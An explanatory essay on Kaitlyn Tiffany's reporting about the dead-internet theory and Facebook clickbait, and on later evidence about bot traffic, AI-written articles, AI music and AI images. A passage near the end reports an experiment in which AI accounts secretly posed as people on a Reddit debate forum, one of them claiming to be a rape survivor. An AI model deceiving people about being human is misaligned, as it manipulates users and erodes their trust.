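# Kaitlyn Tiffany's reporting on machine-made content and the decline of the web

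## Who is Kaitlyn Tiffany, and what has she reported about junk content online?

Kaitlyn Tiffany is an American journalist who covers technology and internet culture for The Atlantic. Two pieces she published there in 2021 bear on whether automated accounts and cheaply made commercial content are crowding people off the web. One is an essay on the "dead-internet theory", the claim that bots and AI-made content replaced most human activity online around 2016 or 2017. The other describes what Facebook showed to a profile she had made as dull as possible. Both came out at least a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. People who argue about "AI slop" still cite the essay.

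Tiffany began at The Verge, a technology news site, writing about pop culture, fandom and online communities, and later covered consumer culture for The Goods, a section of Vox. Macmillan's author page, *Kaitlyn Tiffany*, also lists a podcast she hosted, *Why'd You Push That Button*, about the small choices people make in apps and how those choices affect their social lives. The Atlantic hired her in August 2019. Zacharias (2019), in *Kaitlyn Tiffany joins The Atlantic's tech team*, quoted a staff note in which editors Jeffrey Goldberg and Adrienne LaFrance credited her with "a wealth of weird internet knowledge", and described her Vox work as ranging from face tattoos to palm fronds.

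Tiffany's book *Everything I Need I Get from You* is about boy-band fandom, and its subtitle credits fangirls with creating the internet as we know it. Penguin Random House's *Kaitlyn Tiffany* also lists *On Nobody Famous*, a collection she wrote with her friend Lizzie Plaugic. *The Housewives Underground* has less to do with the web. According to ReadingGroupGuides' *Kaitlyn Tiffany*, it is about the women who picked apart the Warren Report, the US government's official account of the assassination of President John F. Kennedy.

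Fans, amateur assassination researchers and believers in a dead internet all read a public record or a feed far more closely than anyone expected. Tiffany is fond of this habit. In a 2023 interview with the newsletter Embedded (Catucci, *My Internet*), she gave credit to people who "pay ludicrously close attention to things that don't matter". She has also reported on its darker side. After she wrote a story about child-trafficking conspiracy theories, people sent replies for weeks accusing her of being a pedophile, which she missed at the time because she had muted her notifications.

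Tiffany covers junk content as a culture reporter, and both of the 2021 pieces start from what one person can see on a screen. Her Atlantic essay, *The 'Dead-Internet Theory' Is Wrong but Feels True*, opens with a Twitter search that anyone could have repeated. The Facebook piece is an experiment on a single account.

### The vocabulary of junk

Several words for bad online content overlap, and only one of them requires AI.

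**AI slop** is the newest term. Scientific American traces references to it back at least to 2022, and credits a poet and technologist who writes as "deepfates" with popularizing it in a 2024 post on X. The software developer Simon Willison, who took it up soon afterwards, defines slop in *40 posts tagged "slop"* as AI-generated content that is "both unrequested and unreviewed". The dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster, which made it the word of the year for 2025, defines it instead as low-quality digital content that people usually produce in bulk with AI. Willison's definition includes a single chatbot answer that a colleague forwards without reading, which would hardly count under Merriam-Webster's. For arguments about the state of the web, it is useful to combine the two and define slop as low-quality material that someone makes in bulk with generative AI and publishes with little or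 no checking. In May 2025, for example, the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list that attributed nonexistent books to real authors. The newspaper's owner had licensed the section from an outside supplier, and one of the owner's executives admitted that nobody on its own staff had reviewed it.

A **bot** is an account or program that acts online automatically. In February 2026, Willison complained of bots that reply to people's tweets with bland generated comments, often adding a question to keep the exchange going. A bot can also be much simpler and use no generative AI, like an account that posts an alert whenever a sensor registers an earthquake.

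A **content farm** is a business that publishes large amounts of cheap material to earn money from search or social-media traffic. Defector's *Glossy, Gunky, and Ready in Minutes* describes one such Facebook page, Tasteful Recipes, which published 10 to 12 AI-generated posts a day. The writer's feed then filled with AI recipes, including a Caesar salad without anchovies and a "Hot Cocoa Buffalo Chicken Gingerbread Dip with Marshmallow Topping".

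**Search-engine optimization**, or SEO, means shaping pages so that search engines, and now chatbots, rank or cite them. A cook who titles a page "easy chicken Caesar salad recipe" because people type those words into Google is doing SEO, and that is fine. SEO produces junk when someone starts with a search phrase and then writes a page to fit it.

**Engagement farming** is posting whatever draws likes, comments and shares to gain reach or payment. Platformer's *All the most popular posts on Facebook are plagiarized* examined a list of the platform's most-viewed posts and found mostly questions that page owners had copied from Reddit, Quora, Twitter and other sites. One of them, on whether sugar belongs on spaghetti, reached 58.6 million people. The comedian Steve Harvey had tweeted the same question less than a week earlier. The sixth post on the list, a message from President Biden with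 52.8 million views, was the first that Platformer considered even vaguely original.

Someone could make the spaghetti post without AI by copying a question that had already worked elsewhere. Most of the junk on Facebook in 2021 was like this, and it is the setting for Tiffany's experiment.

### The blandest profile on Facebook

Kaitlyn Tiffany's *I Made the World's Blandest Facebook Profile, Just to See What Happens* appeared in The Atlantic in November 2021. The political blogger James Joyner credited it to her when he recommended it, while it was new, in *Tab Clearing*, a roundup of links that also contains the best objection to the article.

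The article responds to a test that Facebook had run on itself. In 2019 and 2020, a researcher at the company created fictitious users to study what the platform would recommend to them. One was "Carol Smith", who had shown no interest in conspiracy theories. Within two days, Nieman Lab recounts, Facebook was suggesting that Smith join groups devoted to QAnon, the conspiracy theory in which Donald Trump secretly fights a cabal of Satanist pedophiles. Smith joined none of them, but within a week her feed was full of groups and pages that broke Facebook's own rules, including those on hate speech and disinformation.

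Tiffany varied Smith's approach by building a profile with no political character and watching what Facebook offered it. The profile got low-quality clickbait, not the extremism Smith had got.

That result is less alarming than Facebook's own, but in one respect more interesting. The public argument about Facebook that autumn was mostly about radicalization, and the company's defense was that extreme and sensational material was less popular than critics supposed. To support this, it had begun publishing quarterly reports on its most widely viewed content. In the first, from August 2021, the Green Bay Packers, soda and CBD ranked ahead of right-wing politics. Perrigo (2021), in *Facebook's Most Viewed Content Report Shows Obscure Posts*, noted that one of the most popular links led to a shop selling CBD vapes, and warned that the report was incomplete. Still, in trying to defend itself against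 charges of extremism, Facebook had documented a good deal of junk, and Tiffany's profile showed much the same thing from the user's side.

Joyner was not persuaded. The feed she described did not match his own 15 years on Facebook, where he saw posts from people he had chosen to follow and "a lot of interesting music videos". He suspected that the bland profile and the way she had created it were as much to blame as the algorithm. In the comments under his post, he wrote, "She was feeding the algorithm junk and got junk in return." Several of his readers said their feeds were also tame, full of friends' pets, cooking and quilting.

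The objection is reasonable, because every page a tester follows or likes changes what the system recommends to her. To separate Facebook's defaults from Tiffany's choices, someone would need to run several profiles, identical except for one feature, over the same weeks. Tiffany had only one. Joyner's comparison also has a weakness, because Facebook could draw on his 15 years of friendships and follows, while a new account gives it almost nothing. A recommendation system with so little information tends to show whatever holds other people's attention, which on Facebook in 2021 included stolen questions about spaghetti. Tiffany and Joyner could therefore both have described their feeds accurately.

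Tiffany's own TikTok account fits this reading. She told Embedded in 2023 that her feed there was "disgusting and harrowing and not in a fun way", because she rarely opened the app except to watch videos her sisters sent and wouldn't make the effort to like and share things to teach it what she wanted. Her complaint is close to Joyner's point, even though he was criticizing her. It also puts an odd burden on users, since a feed that becomes tolerable only after the user has trained it still serves junk to everyone who hasn't.

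In a later test, in April 2024, Guardian Australia set up Facebook and Instagram accounts on a blank phone with an unused email address, posing as a generic 24-year-old man in Melbourne, and then gave them no input. *We unleashed Facebook and Instagram's algorithms on blank accounts* (2024) reports that after three months the accounts were full of sexist and misogynistic content. This weakens the idea that junk appears only when a tester asks for it, though one profile is little evidence of which junk a newcomer will get. Tiffany's test and the Guardian's differed in year, country and how much the tester did, and nobody can tell from two accounts which difference mattered.

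A single profile also can't show how much of what Americans saw on Facebook in 2021 was clickbait. A list of the most-viewed posts is not much better, because it leaves out everything below the top. Data from a panel of real users comes closer. The Markup's *Facebook Isn't Telling You How Popular Right-Wing Content Is on the Platform* (2021), which came out the same week as Tiffany's article, used such data from July to September 2021. Facebook had named UNICEF, ABC News and the CDC among the most popular sources of information in that quarter. The Markup found that people saw sensationalist news and viral content with little original reporting as often as content from many mainstream sources, and in many cases more often. The panel can support a claim about what circulated among its members. Tiffany's profile supports only the narrower claim that, in late 2021, a person with no notable political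 views could join Facebook and be shown clickbait.

Hao (2021), in *How Facebook and Google fund global misinformation*, reported the same month that the two companies were paying millions of dollars to the operators of clickbait pages around the world. Tiffany's test shows what readers see of that business. The payments help explain why there was so much of this material to recommend, and the companies were making them before a chatbot could write the posts.

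### Since ChatGPT

Tiffany is not known to have published an article about AI-made content since ChatGPT's release. A November 2025 Atlantic profile of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives web pages in bulk, appears under her name in one online index, but apparently only because she posted about it.

The closest Tiffany comes to reporting on junk content online is a columnist's asides in a light questionnaire for Embedded. She said she had sworn never to read other people's screenshots of "funny" ChatGPT answers, but gave in in July, when someone asked it for an Instagram caption to mark ten years since being tortured in a shipping container. She thought the bot "did great!"

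She was gloomier about Twitter, which she called "basically useless" since Elon Musk had bought it. The people who made her laugh no longer appeared in her feed, and she had to search for them by name. But she dated the decline to 2020, before Musk bought the site. She blamed the most annoying people on both sides of the culture war, who had too much time to spend online, and the rewards for saying irritating or obvious things, which had grown too great. She was describing engagement farming by people, not bots, and some of them may not have known they were doing it. She still did not expect to leave until the site shut down completely because, she said, "It's habit."

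Her employer, The Atlantic, has since partnered with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The magazine states in a podcast transcript that the "corporate partnership" began in 2024.

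## What did her 2021 essay on the "dead internet" find and argue?

Kaitlyn Tiffany's essay on the dead-internet theory came out on August 31, 2021, a little over two months before her Facebook experiment. It ran under two headlines, "Maybe You Missed It, but the Internet 'Died' Five Years Ago" and "The 'Dead-Internet Theory' Is Wrong but Feels True." The second summarizes her argument fairly. She thinks the big platforms have made people so repetitive that a reader could easily believe bots and AI have replaced them, although she doesn't believe this has happened.

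### The "i hate texting" tweets

Tiffany begins her Atlantic essay with a Twitter search for the phrase "i hate texting". An account called @pixyIuvr, with a glowing heart for a profile picture, had tweeted "i hate texting i just want to hold ur hand" and got 16,000 likes. Two accounts with pink orbs for profile pictures got even more: @f41rygf got nearly 33,000 for "i hate texting just come live with me", and @itspureluv got more than 48,000 for "i hate texting i just wanna kiss u". Some Twitter users, she writes, had pointed to accounts like these as possible evidence for the dead internet theory.

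A bot could have written all three tweets. They share a fixed opening with an interchangeable ending, and a simple script can fill in a template like that without AI. But a teenager who saw the hand-holding tweet do well could also have written the next one, and people often copy each other's jokes this way. Or someone with one or more accounts could have been farming engagement by reposting whatever had worked before. The odd spelling of @f41rygf is ambiguous too. People put numbers in a username when the one they want is taken, and so do people who register accounts in bulk.

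The search results show that a formula was popular, but not whether people or bots were writing the tweets. The likes don't settle this, because either can like the other's tweets. Likes were also cheap. The New York Times' *The Flourishing Business of Fake YouTube Views* (2018) describes a man in Ottawa who sold a thousand YouTube views for $13.99 and included 100 free likes. To tell the explanations apart, an investigator would want each account's login records and full posting history, and only Twitter had all of that.

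Users who guessed that an account was a bot were often wrong. Yoel Roth, then Twitter's head of site integrity, set up an internal analysis that sent him a daily sample of tweets in which one person had answered another with some version of "Whatever, bot." For weeks, he checked the accused accounts one by one for any that were automated, fake or part of a Russian campaign. "The number was zero," he said in an article on Twitter's blog. Twitter had an obvious interest in that answer, and people in the middle of an argument are an unusual sample. Roth's result doesn't prove that @pixyIuvr isn't a bot, but it is a good reason not to trust the feeling that an account must be one.

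### IlluminatiPirate's post

In January 2021, Tiffany came across a new thread on the forum Agora Road's Macintosh Cafe. A user named IlluminatiPirate had titled it "Dead Internet Theory: Most of the Internet is Fake." Over the next few months, the thread became what she calls the "ur-text" for people interested in the idea.

IlluminatiPirate reposted someone else's text. Know Your Meme's *Dead Internet Theory* traces it to a September 2019 post on either 4chan or Wizardchan, two anonymous message boards. A year later someone shared it on 4chan's paranormal board, where it drew over 330 replies. IlluminatiPirate's version, posted on January 5, 2021, added a rough timeline with 2017 as the turning point.

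The evidence in the post is mostly the writer's own memories. The writer recalled that people they knew online had vanished without a goodbye, that the same 4chan threads had reappeared in later years with the same pictures and replies, and that some web pages had different contents on a phone than in a desktop browser. Modern fiction seemed so sterile to the writer that they concluded algorithms must be producing it. They also saw a single entity growing through a series of memes from "raptor Jesus" to Pepe the Frog.

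Most of this has an ordinary explanation. People drift away from forums. 4chan deletes its old threads, so users have to repost the ones they liked, and many websites send phones a different version of a page. The rest is a complaint about how the web feels, which the writer puts well in a passage quoted by Felton (2024) in *Dead Internet Theory*: the internet is "like a hot air balloon with nothing inside".

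The post also runs together four claims, and each needs different evidence:

- Much of the activity online is automated.
- AI produces much of the content that seems to come from people.
- Real people are now a minority online.
- Governments and companies planned all this, with help from paid influencers, to control what people think and to sell them things.

Tiffany grants the first claim, citing a 2016 report in which the security firm Imperva examined more than 16.7 billion visits to 100,000 websites and attributed 52 percent of the traffic to bots. That figure measures visits, not posts. If one person writes a recipe and a thousand search-engine crawlers fetch it, nearly all the traffic is automated even though a human wrote every word. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which gives the same 52 percent, points out that many bots are harmless or even helpful. So the first claim can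 be true while the next two are false.

She rejects the second claim, at least on the scale IlluminatiPirate has in mind, and the history of the technology supports her. The theory dates the internet's death to 2016 or early 2017. OpenAI released its first GPT language model in 2018. GPT-3, which could often write a convincing paragraph, came out in 2020, and OpenAI was still restricting access to it when the essay was published. A bot needs very little skill to pass for a person in an eight-word tweet about texting, so *What to Know About the "Dead Internet" Theory*, a news explainer that the Mykonos Ticker reposted, goes a little too far when it adds that the bots of the time "couldn't generate convincing content". But filling most of the web with machine-written articles, arguments and stories in 2016 would have taken a secret system years ahead of anything public.

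The third claim is harder to refute directly, because nobody had counted the people. Futurism's *Creepy Conspiracy Theory Claims the Internet "Died" Years Ago*, which drew on Tiffany's essay, reassured readers that people were still making much of what they saw online, "for now", but gave no figures. Tiffany has good reason to call the theory wrong about the technology and the plot. It was also very reasonable to believe, even without a count, that humans were still the majority in 2021.

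She treats the fourth claim as a joke. IlluminatiPirate had accused the US government of "artificial intelligence powered gaslighting of the entire world population". In the passage reprinted in Boing Boing's *The weird new conspiracy theory that the Internet has been dead* (2021), Tiffany writes that the conspirators' intention is, "of course, to control our thoughts and get us to purchase stuff". Boing Boing's writer agreed that there was no plot, but thought the part about selling was close to the truth, since companies openly try to manipulate people into buying things.

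Known bot operators also don't look like a cabal. Martin Vassilev, the view seller in Ottawa, worked from home and had been on welfare before he went into the business. He was trying to make a living, and within about 18 months he had a house and a white BMW. Between January and August 2018, he sold about 15 million YouTube views.

### The Inversion and the Berlin critic

IlluminatiPirate had one good source, Max Read's 2018 New York magazine article *How Much of the Internet Is Fake?*, which made a piece of YouTube jargon famous.

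According to YouTube, at one point in 2013 bots posing as people accounted for as much of its traffic as real visitors did. Some employees worried about how this would affect the system that detected fake visits. Such systems look for departures from the normal pattern, so if most visits are fake, the system may start to pass bots and flag people. YouTube's engineers called this "the Inversion."

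It did not happen. As The New York Times reported, YouTube blamed the surge on an attack, and its engineers fixed the problem. By 2018 the company said it was working to keep fake views below 1 percent of the total. On a site with billions of views a day, that limit could still allow tens of millions of fake ones a day.

Read gave the word a second meaning. He thought the internet had crossed that line in 2018, in perception rather than "in some strict numerical sense". Real things had begun to seem slightly fake, and fake things had begun to seem real. In an NPR interview, Spokane Public Radio's *How Much Of The Internet Is Fake?* (2018), he gave the example of someone on Twitter who was going viral that morning for accusing Netflix of faking a wave of memes about its film *Bird Box*. Read looked into it and found ordinary people who liked the film and wanted to make jokes about it.

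Tiffany's essay includes the Inversion as part of the true history behind the theory, but it supports the theory less than believers suppose. At YouTube, the word referred to something engineers feared in one year and then prevented. Read uses it to describe a mood, which isn't evidence that the *Bird Box* fans were bots. That mood is, however, very close to what Tiffany means by "feels true".

Tiffany also quotes Caroline Busta, a Berlin-based writer who founded the media platform New Models and, according to the KW Institute for Contemporary Art, used to edit the art journal *Texte zur Kunst*. According to the encyclopedia entry *Dead Internet theory*, Busta told Tiffany that much of the post was paranoid fantasy, but she agreed with its overarching idea.

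Tiffany reaches almost the same conclusion, and Busta's presence in the essay shows that the theory could appeal to someone who did not believe in the plot. Busta's agreement is evidence of how the web felt to a person who thinks about it for a living, but not of how many accounts were bots.

### Why a false theory feels true

Tiffany writes that the dead-internet people "kind of have a point", unlike other conspiracy theorists online, whom she finds boring, gullible or driven by odd politics. Her reason has more to do with people than with machines. The Swaddle's *What the 'Dead Internet Theory' Predicted About the Future of Digital Life* quotes her argument that the big platforms encourage users to repeat "the same conversations and arcs of feeling and cycles of outrage". People may then "find themselves acting like bots", responding on impulse to posts that someone probably wrote to get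 that response.

The texting tweets show how this could work. Twitter displays a like count under every tweet, so people can see which sentences do well and copy them. The copies that do well reach more people, who copy them again. A reader then sees the same sentence for the third time that week, from an account with a pink orb as its profile picture, and can't check who is behind it. The theory is wrong about the single cause it gives for the repetition and the reader's doubt, but it accurately describes the experience of using Twitter.

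This is an argument about trust. Read had written that the internet had lost "trust" and not "truth", by which he meant the sense that people and things online are what they claim to be. A reader who has lost that sense will fall for some bots and accuse some real people, such as *Bird Box* fans, of being bots. More facts about bots may not help, because each true story about fakery gives readers another reason to suspect real people.

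In The New Atlantis in 2023, Robert Mariani described a similar "gut instinct" that something impersonal and manipulative could be hiding behind what look like individual accounts. He read the theory as part conspiracy theory and part creepypasta, a kind of horror story that people copy and pass around online. This fits the audience Tiffany saw, which included people who need not believe the theory. According to The Week's *What is the dead internet theory?*, she thought it was spreading through "true believers, sarcastic trolls, and idly curious lovers of chitchat".

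Her explanation is plausible but hard to test, and loneliness and nostalgia offer another one. The writer of the original post missed the internet of 2007 and the people who used to be on it. A lonely, nostalgic person might find today's web empty however the platforms ranked their posts. The Week quotes a description of the post as steeped in "unease, paranoia and loneliness", which fits this reading. But nostalgia can't explain why three accounts posted nearly the same sentence, while Tiffany's account can. Both probably play a part, with loneliness mattering more to the person who wrote the post and repetition mattering more to the people who later found it convincing.

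### Did the essay help the theory spread?

Reporters who cover fringe ideas risk promoting them. In a passage that Willison (2020) reposted, the technology journalist Kevin Roose asked when the benefit of telling people about new misinformation outweighs the possible harm. He joked about a "normie tipping point", when people who don't spend all day online start asking reporters what is going on. Before that point, most of the people who learn of a bad idea may learn of it from the article.

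Tiffany's essay is open to this objection. The theory was still fairly obscure in the summer of 2021, and The Week credits her with taking it mainstream. Two weeks after the essay appeared, a YouTube channel called All Time posted the first of three videos on the subject, which together drew over 1.8 million views. The timing doesn't prove that her essay was the cause, and she was describing an audience that was already growing. The theory also did not stay harmless. Know Your Meme records a January 2023 post on Reddit's conspiracy forum that cited, as evidence for the theory, a report that some doctors who had promoted masks and vaccines did not exist.

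Tiffany said the theory was wrong, and early readers understood her. Boing Boing's writer called the theory "very clearly bullshit" and felt nostalgic for a time when conspiracy theories seemed merely ridiculous. People who saw only a headline could more easily have missed this. "Wrong but Feels True" includes the correction, but "the Internet 'Died' Five Years Ago," the version Fortune cited four years later, signals it only with the quotation marks around "Died." That headline was a mistake, but on balance she was right to publish the essay, since a debunking that ignored the sameness of Twitter would not have persuaded anyone who had noticed it.

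### From fringe forum to Sam Altman

Early coverage treated the dead internet theory as a curiosity, but by October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, The Swaddle was suggesting it might prove prophetic. It quoted Tiffany alongside the futurist Timothy Shoup, who predicted that AI would generate nearly 99 percent of the internet by 2025 or 2026. Tiffany's argument was about what the platforms were doing to people in 2021 and did not depend on any such forecast.

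ChatGPT removed the technical objection to the second claim, at least for the years after its release. In 2023, users of X (formerly Twitter) began posting screenshots of apparent bots with the words "Dead Internet Theory". Others replied that many real people are "vapid and brainless", a harsher version of Tiffany's point. Academics also took up the essay. In *Is computational creativity flourishing on the dead internet?*, Broad (2024) cites Tiffany in saying that the theory has a grain of truth. He calls the theory itself "obviously not true", but finds that bots built to gain followers and drive engagement are making a growing number of posts.

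The best-known converts to the theory came in the autumn of 2025. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that he "never took the dead internet theory that seriously", but that there now seemed to be a lot of accounts run by large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. In October, according to Fortune (2025), the Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian said on the podcast TBPN that "so much of the internet is now just dead", and blamed bots and "quasi-AI, LinkedIn slop".

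Neither Altman nor Ohanian gave a count. Altman was describing his impression of one website, and his company makes the best-known models of the kind he was complaining about. Both men dropped the government plot, which was the point of IlluminatiPirate's post, but kept the suspicion that the account on the other side of the screen is a program. Ohanian thought this suspicion had made "proof of life", such as a live audience, very valuable.

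## Has evidence since ChatGPT borne out her account?

The evidence has mostly borne out Kaitlyn Tiffany's account, although one of her best arguments no longer holds. In 2021, she could dismiss the idea that AI had filled the web because no AI was capable of it. By one good estimate, AI now writes about half of new online articles. But people still make most of what others read and listen to in the few places where anyone has measured this, and nobody has uncovered a conspiracy. Tiffany's complaint about the platforms has held up best. They rewarded people for posting the same thing over and over, which AI turned out to do very well.

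The evidence is easy to misread because people often conflate four measures: how much web traffic is automated, how much material AI produces, how much of that material people see, and whether they still trust what they see.

### Bot traffic

Rogelberg (October 2025) wrote in *Reddit cofounder Alexis Ohanian says ‘so much of the internet is dead’* that security companies' data "increasingly confirms the worldview of the IlluminatiPirate", the forum user whose post Tiffany had made famous. The article reported that Cloudflare, which manages traffic for more than a fifth of the web, had attributed nearly a third of internet traffic to bots, and that Imperva had attributed about half.

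The figures differ mainly because the two companies measure different parts of the internet. Cloudflare counts requests across its whole network. Imperva counts them on the websites and apps that its customers pay it to defend, where bots concentrate on login pages and checkouts. Imperva also defines automated traffic more broadly, according to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026).

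Both figures have since gone up. The *Bad Bot Report* (2026) from Thales, which owns Imperva, gives 53 percent for 2025. Using Cloudflare's data, TechnologyChecker puts bots at 35.5 percent of all requests in the third quarter of 2026, up from 30.1 percent a year earlier. But Brady (2026) reported in *Bots now outnumber human traffic on the web* that Cloudflare attributed almost 60 percent of requests to bots, and that bots had overtaken people in May, over a year before Cloudflare's chief executive expected.

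Cloudflare seems to count requests in two ways. Belson (2025) explains in *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review* that the company sometimes counts only requests for HTML, the file that holds a page's text and layout. When a person opens a recipe, the browser also requests photos, fonts and scripts, which add to the human share of all requests. Many crawlers request only the HTML. On December 2, 2025, people made 47 percent of HTML requests, and around that time they made about 70 percent of all requests. The 60 percent figure is probably for HTML too.

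These companies count visits, not fake posts, so someone who pastes a chatbot's essay into Facebook by hand counts as human traffic. Of the AI traffic that Thales could identify, 85 percent came from crawlers that gather training data. The bots that Thales calls "bad" try stolen passwords, copy data and buy up goods for resale. They are a serious problem for a bank, but they don't fill people's feeds with posts like the tweets about texting.

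Later figures support Tiffany's point that much web traffic is automated, but they cast doubt on the statistic she used. She cited Imperva's finding that bots made up 52 percent of traffic in 2016. In the ten-year series that Thales, Imperva's owner, now publishes, bots made up 39 percent that year and didn't pass half until 2024. The company has presumably changed what it counts.

### What AI makes and what people see

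The best-known estimate of AI writing comes from Graphite, a marketing agency that specializes in search. For *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, Graphite drew 55,400 English-language articles at random from Common Crawl, the web archive, and ran them through three AI detectors. It counted an article as AI-generated if most of its text appeared to be written with AI. For the one detector that gives only an overall verdict, it counted "mixed" articles as AI. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, AI articles made up 36 percent of new ones, and within two years 48 percent. Since early 2025, the share has stayed near 50 percent.

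AI detectors have a poor reputation, so Graphite tested these first. Each detector wrongly flagged fewer than 2 percent of 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT, which people almost certainly wrote. Each also missed, on average, fewer than 2 percent of 6,000 articles that the researchers generated with three recent models. The researchers didn't test articles that AI drafts and a person then rewrites, which is probably how many people now work. The sample also includes only pages whose code labels them as articles, a label publishers add largely to help search engines. That leaves out most of what Tiffany was writing about, such as tweets.

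*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) looked at web pages more generally. After correcting for its detector's errors, it estimated that about one in four pages in an August 2026 crawl had text that AI had written or edited. It also found that growth was speeding up, while Graphite had found a plateau. Both could be right, because a crawl includes old pages as well as new ones. If half of new articles come from AI, the share across the whole web can keep rising for years. That wouldn't explain the acceleration, however, and AI may also be spreading to kinds of page that Graphite left out.

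Both estimates are far below what some people expected. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) cites a 2022 Europol report that predicted 90 percent of online content would be AI-generated by 2026. The share may be much lower on social media than among articles. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites a study that classified about 2.5 percent of 982,000 Reddit posts as AI-generated, compared with roughly 40 percent of articles on Medium and Quora. The Reddit data end in July 2024, so the share there has probably risen since.

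People upload a lot of AI-generated music, but few listen to it. Deezer, a French streaming service, receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, and on peak days they make up more than half of all uploads. Yet they account for only 1 to 3 percent of streams, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). Even that overstates their popularity, because up to 85 percent of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, which usually means that someone had bots play the songs to collect royalties. Bots playing AI-generated music is about as close to a dead internet as anyone has documented.

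Listeners haven't necessarily rejected AI music. Deezer has so far kept over 42 million AI tracks out of its recommendations, so many users will rarely come across them. New songs, whoever made them, also have to compete with decades of older ones. The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026) reports that AI bands are getting millions of streams on Spotify, where listeners aren't told how the music was made.

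### AI pictures on Facebook

Facebook, unlike Deezer, recommended AI material to people who hadn't asked for it. DiResta and Goldstein (2024), in *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth*, studied 125 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. The median page had 81,000 followers. A picture of a kitchen drew 40 million views and 1.9 million interactions in the third quarter of 2023, making it one of the ten most-viewed posts on the platform. An image of Jesus as a crab, worshipped by other crabs and captioned "Made it with my own hands!", got 209,000 reactions.

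The operators mostly seem to have wanted money or an audience. Spammers left a link in the first comment, often to a content farm full of ads. Scammers offered products that didn't exist or tried to get personal details from commenters. Some operators had taken over other people's pages. One page belonged to a touring band and had about 9,400 followers until December 2023, when it became "Life Nature" and gained more than 300,000 followers in about a week. DiResta and Goldstein inferred these motives without interviewing any operators, but the motive is easy to infer when someone keeps posting links to the same ad-filled website.

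Facebook could also pay for such posts directly. Its owner, Meta, ran an invitation-only bonus program that paid creators according to how well their posts performed, and photos could qualify. A page owner in a program like this doesn't need a website or a product. Every comment of "beautiful!" helps a picture reach more people, which earns the owner money. A woodcarver might have one new carving a month, while someone with an image generator can post dozens of pictures a day, drop the themes that fail and repeat the ones that work. The pages in the study went through phases like this, posting a batch of snow carvings, then watermelon carvings, then elaborate plates of sushi.

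This is the same business that produced the stolen question about sugar on spaghetti in 2021. Several of the pages were older than the image generators and had mostly posted clickbait links before their owners switched to AI pictures and began posting more often. Facebook was also showing users more posts from sources they had no connection to. Those posts made up 8 percent of views in the feed in the spring of 2021, a few months before Tiffany's article on her bland profile, and 24 percent by the third quarter of 2023.

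The study is now old, and it did not survey Facebook as a whole. DiResta and Goldstein found the pages by hand, partly by looking for mistakes such as a statue with three hands, so they would have missed anyone who was more careful. Their own feeds began to fill with AI images only after they had clicked on many of them, so James Joyner's objection to Tiffany's experiment applies here too. But two of their colleagues had seen such images before they started looking, and the 40 million views don't depend on anyone's test account.

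### Writing for chatbots

Shopify, which sells software for online shops, has published at least 60 ranked lists of e-commerce platforms and always puts itself first. *Your Search Results Are Getting Sloptimized*, a June 2026 Atlantic article not known to be Tiffany's, reports that ChatGPT named Shopify first when the magazine's reporter asked for the best way to set up an online storefront. The chatbot's citations included Shopify's own rankings. The design company Figma has at least six lists like this, and the project-management company ClickUp has nearly 300. A Figma spokesperson said the lists help people understand what the company does and how it compares with other tools.

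Chatbots rely heavily on rankings of the best companies in a field and, The Atlantic found, fail to distinguish independent reviews from the ones that brands publish about themselves. Few human readers would take a company's word that it is the best. Whether AI wrote the rankings hardly matters. In 2021, Tiffany worried that platforms were encouraging people to act like bots, and companies have now gone further by writing for bots.

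Independent sites are losing readers. A former executive at the ad network Raptive told The Atlantic that when Google shows an AI response, other sites get about half the traffic they would from an ordinary search. ChatGPT links account for less than 0.5 percent of traffic across Raptive's 6,500 publishers. A co-founder of the recipe site Inspired Taste doesn't want chatbots to find his recipes, because he expects them to steal the recipes or mix in parts of someone else's.

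It is less clear how much AI writing reaches people who search. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* found that people had written 86 percent of the articles ranking in Google and 82 percent of those that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited. *RAG Collapse* (2026) reports much less reassuring figures for ChatGPT. It classified 38.9 percent of the pages ChatGPT cited in January 2026 as AI-generated, and 42.7 percent in June. The two studies put different questions to the chatbots, so the jump from the 18 percent AI-generated share in Graphite's study may not be real. The rise between January and June is better evidence, because *RAG Collapse* used the same set of questions in both months.

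### Can people still tell?

Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested AI on users of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum of 3.8 million people who post opinions and invite others to argue with them. Ho reports in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that the team tried to launch 34 accounts. Within two weeks, 21 of them had been shadow-banned, so nobody else in the forum could see their posts. The other 13 kept going, and the bots posted about 1,700 comments in all. One bot posed as a rape survivor, and another as a Black critic of the Black Lives Matter movement.

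The moderators learned of the experiment when the researchers told them in the spring of 2025. The moderators filed an ethics complaint, Reddit threatened legal action, and the team decided not to publish its results. The experiment is therefore poor evidence of how persuasive the bots were, and it can't show how common such bots are, since the researchers planted these themselves. But it shows that a handful of AI accounts could pass as people for months in a forum with strict rules and attentive moderators. One moderator, Logan MacGregor, had joined because it seemed "a safe human place for the exchange of ideas", and said he felt violated.

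Yoel Roth checked accounts that Twitter users had called bots and found that the accusers were wrong every time. On r/changemyview, people were arguing with real bots, and the moderators found out only when the researchers told them. People can evidently mistake humans for bots and bots for humans, as we would expect from Max Read's point about lost trust.

People are no better at recognizing AI music. In October 2025, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults in eight countries for Deezer (2025). Respondents heard two AI songs and one by humans, and 97 percent couldn't tell which was which, according to Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026). If passing meant labeling all three songs correctly, about 12.5 percent of people would pass by flipping a coin for each. Only 3 percent passed, so either the AI songs misled people or many of them said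 they didn't know.

A year later, 74 percent of streaming users in a new survey thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) compared this with Deezer's internal data, in which 57 percent of people did have some. The two figures may not describe the same people, but they can't both be right about a typical listener, and Deezer's relies less on guesswork. Both figures are consistent with AI's tiny share of streams, since one forgotten song is enough to put someone in the 57 percent.

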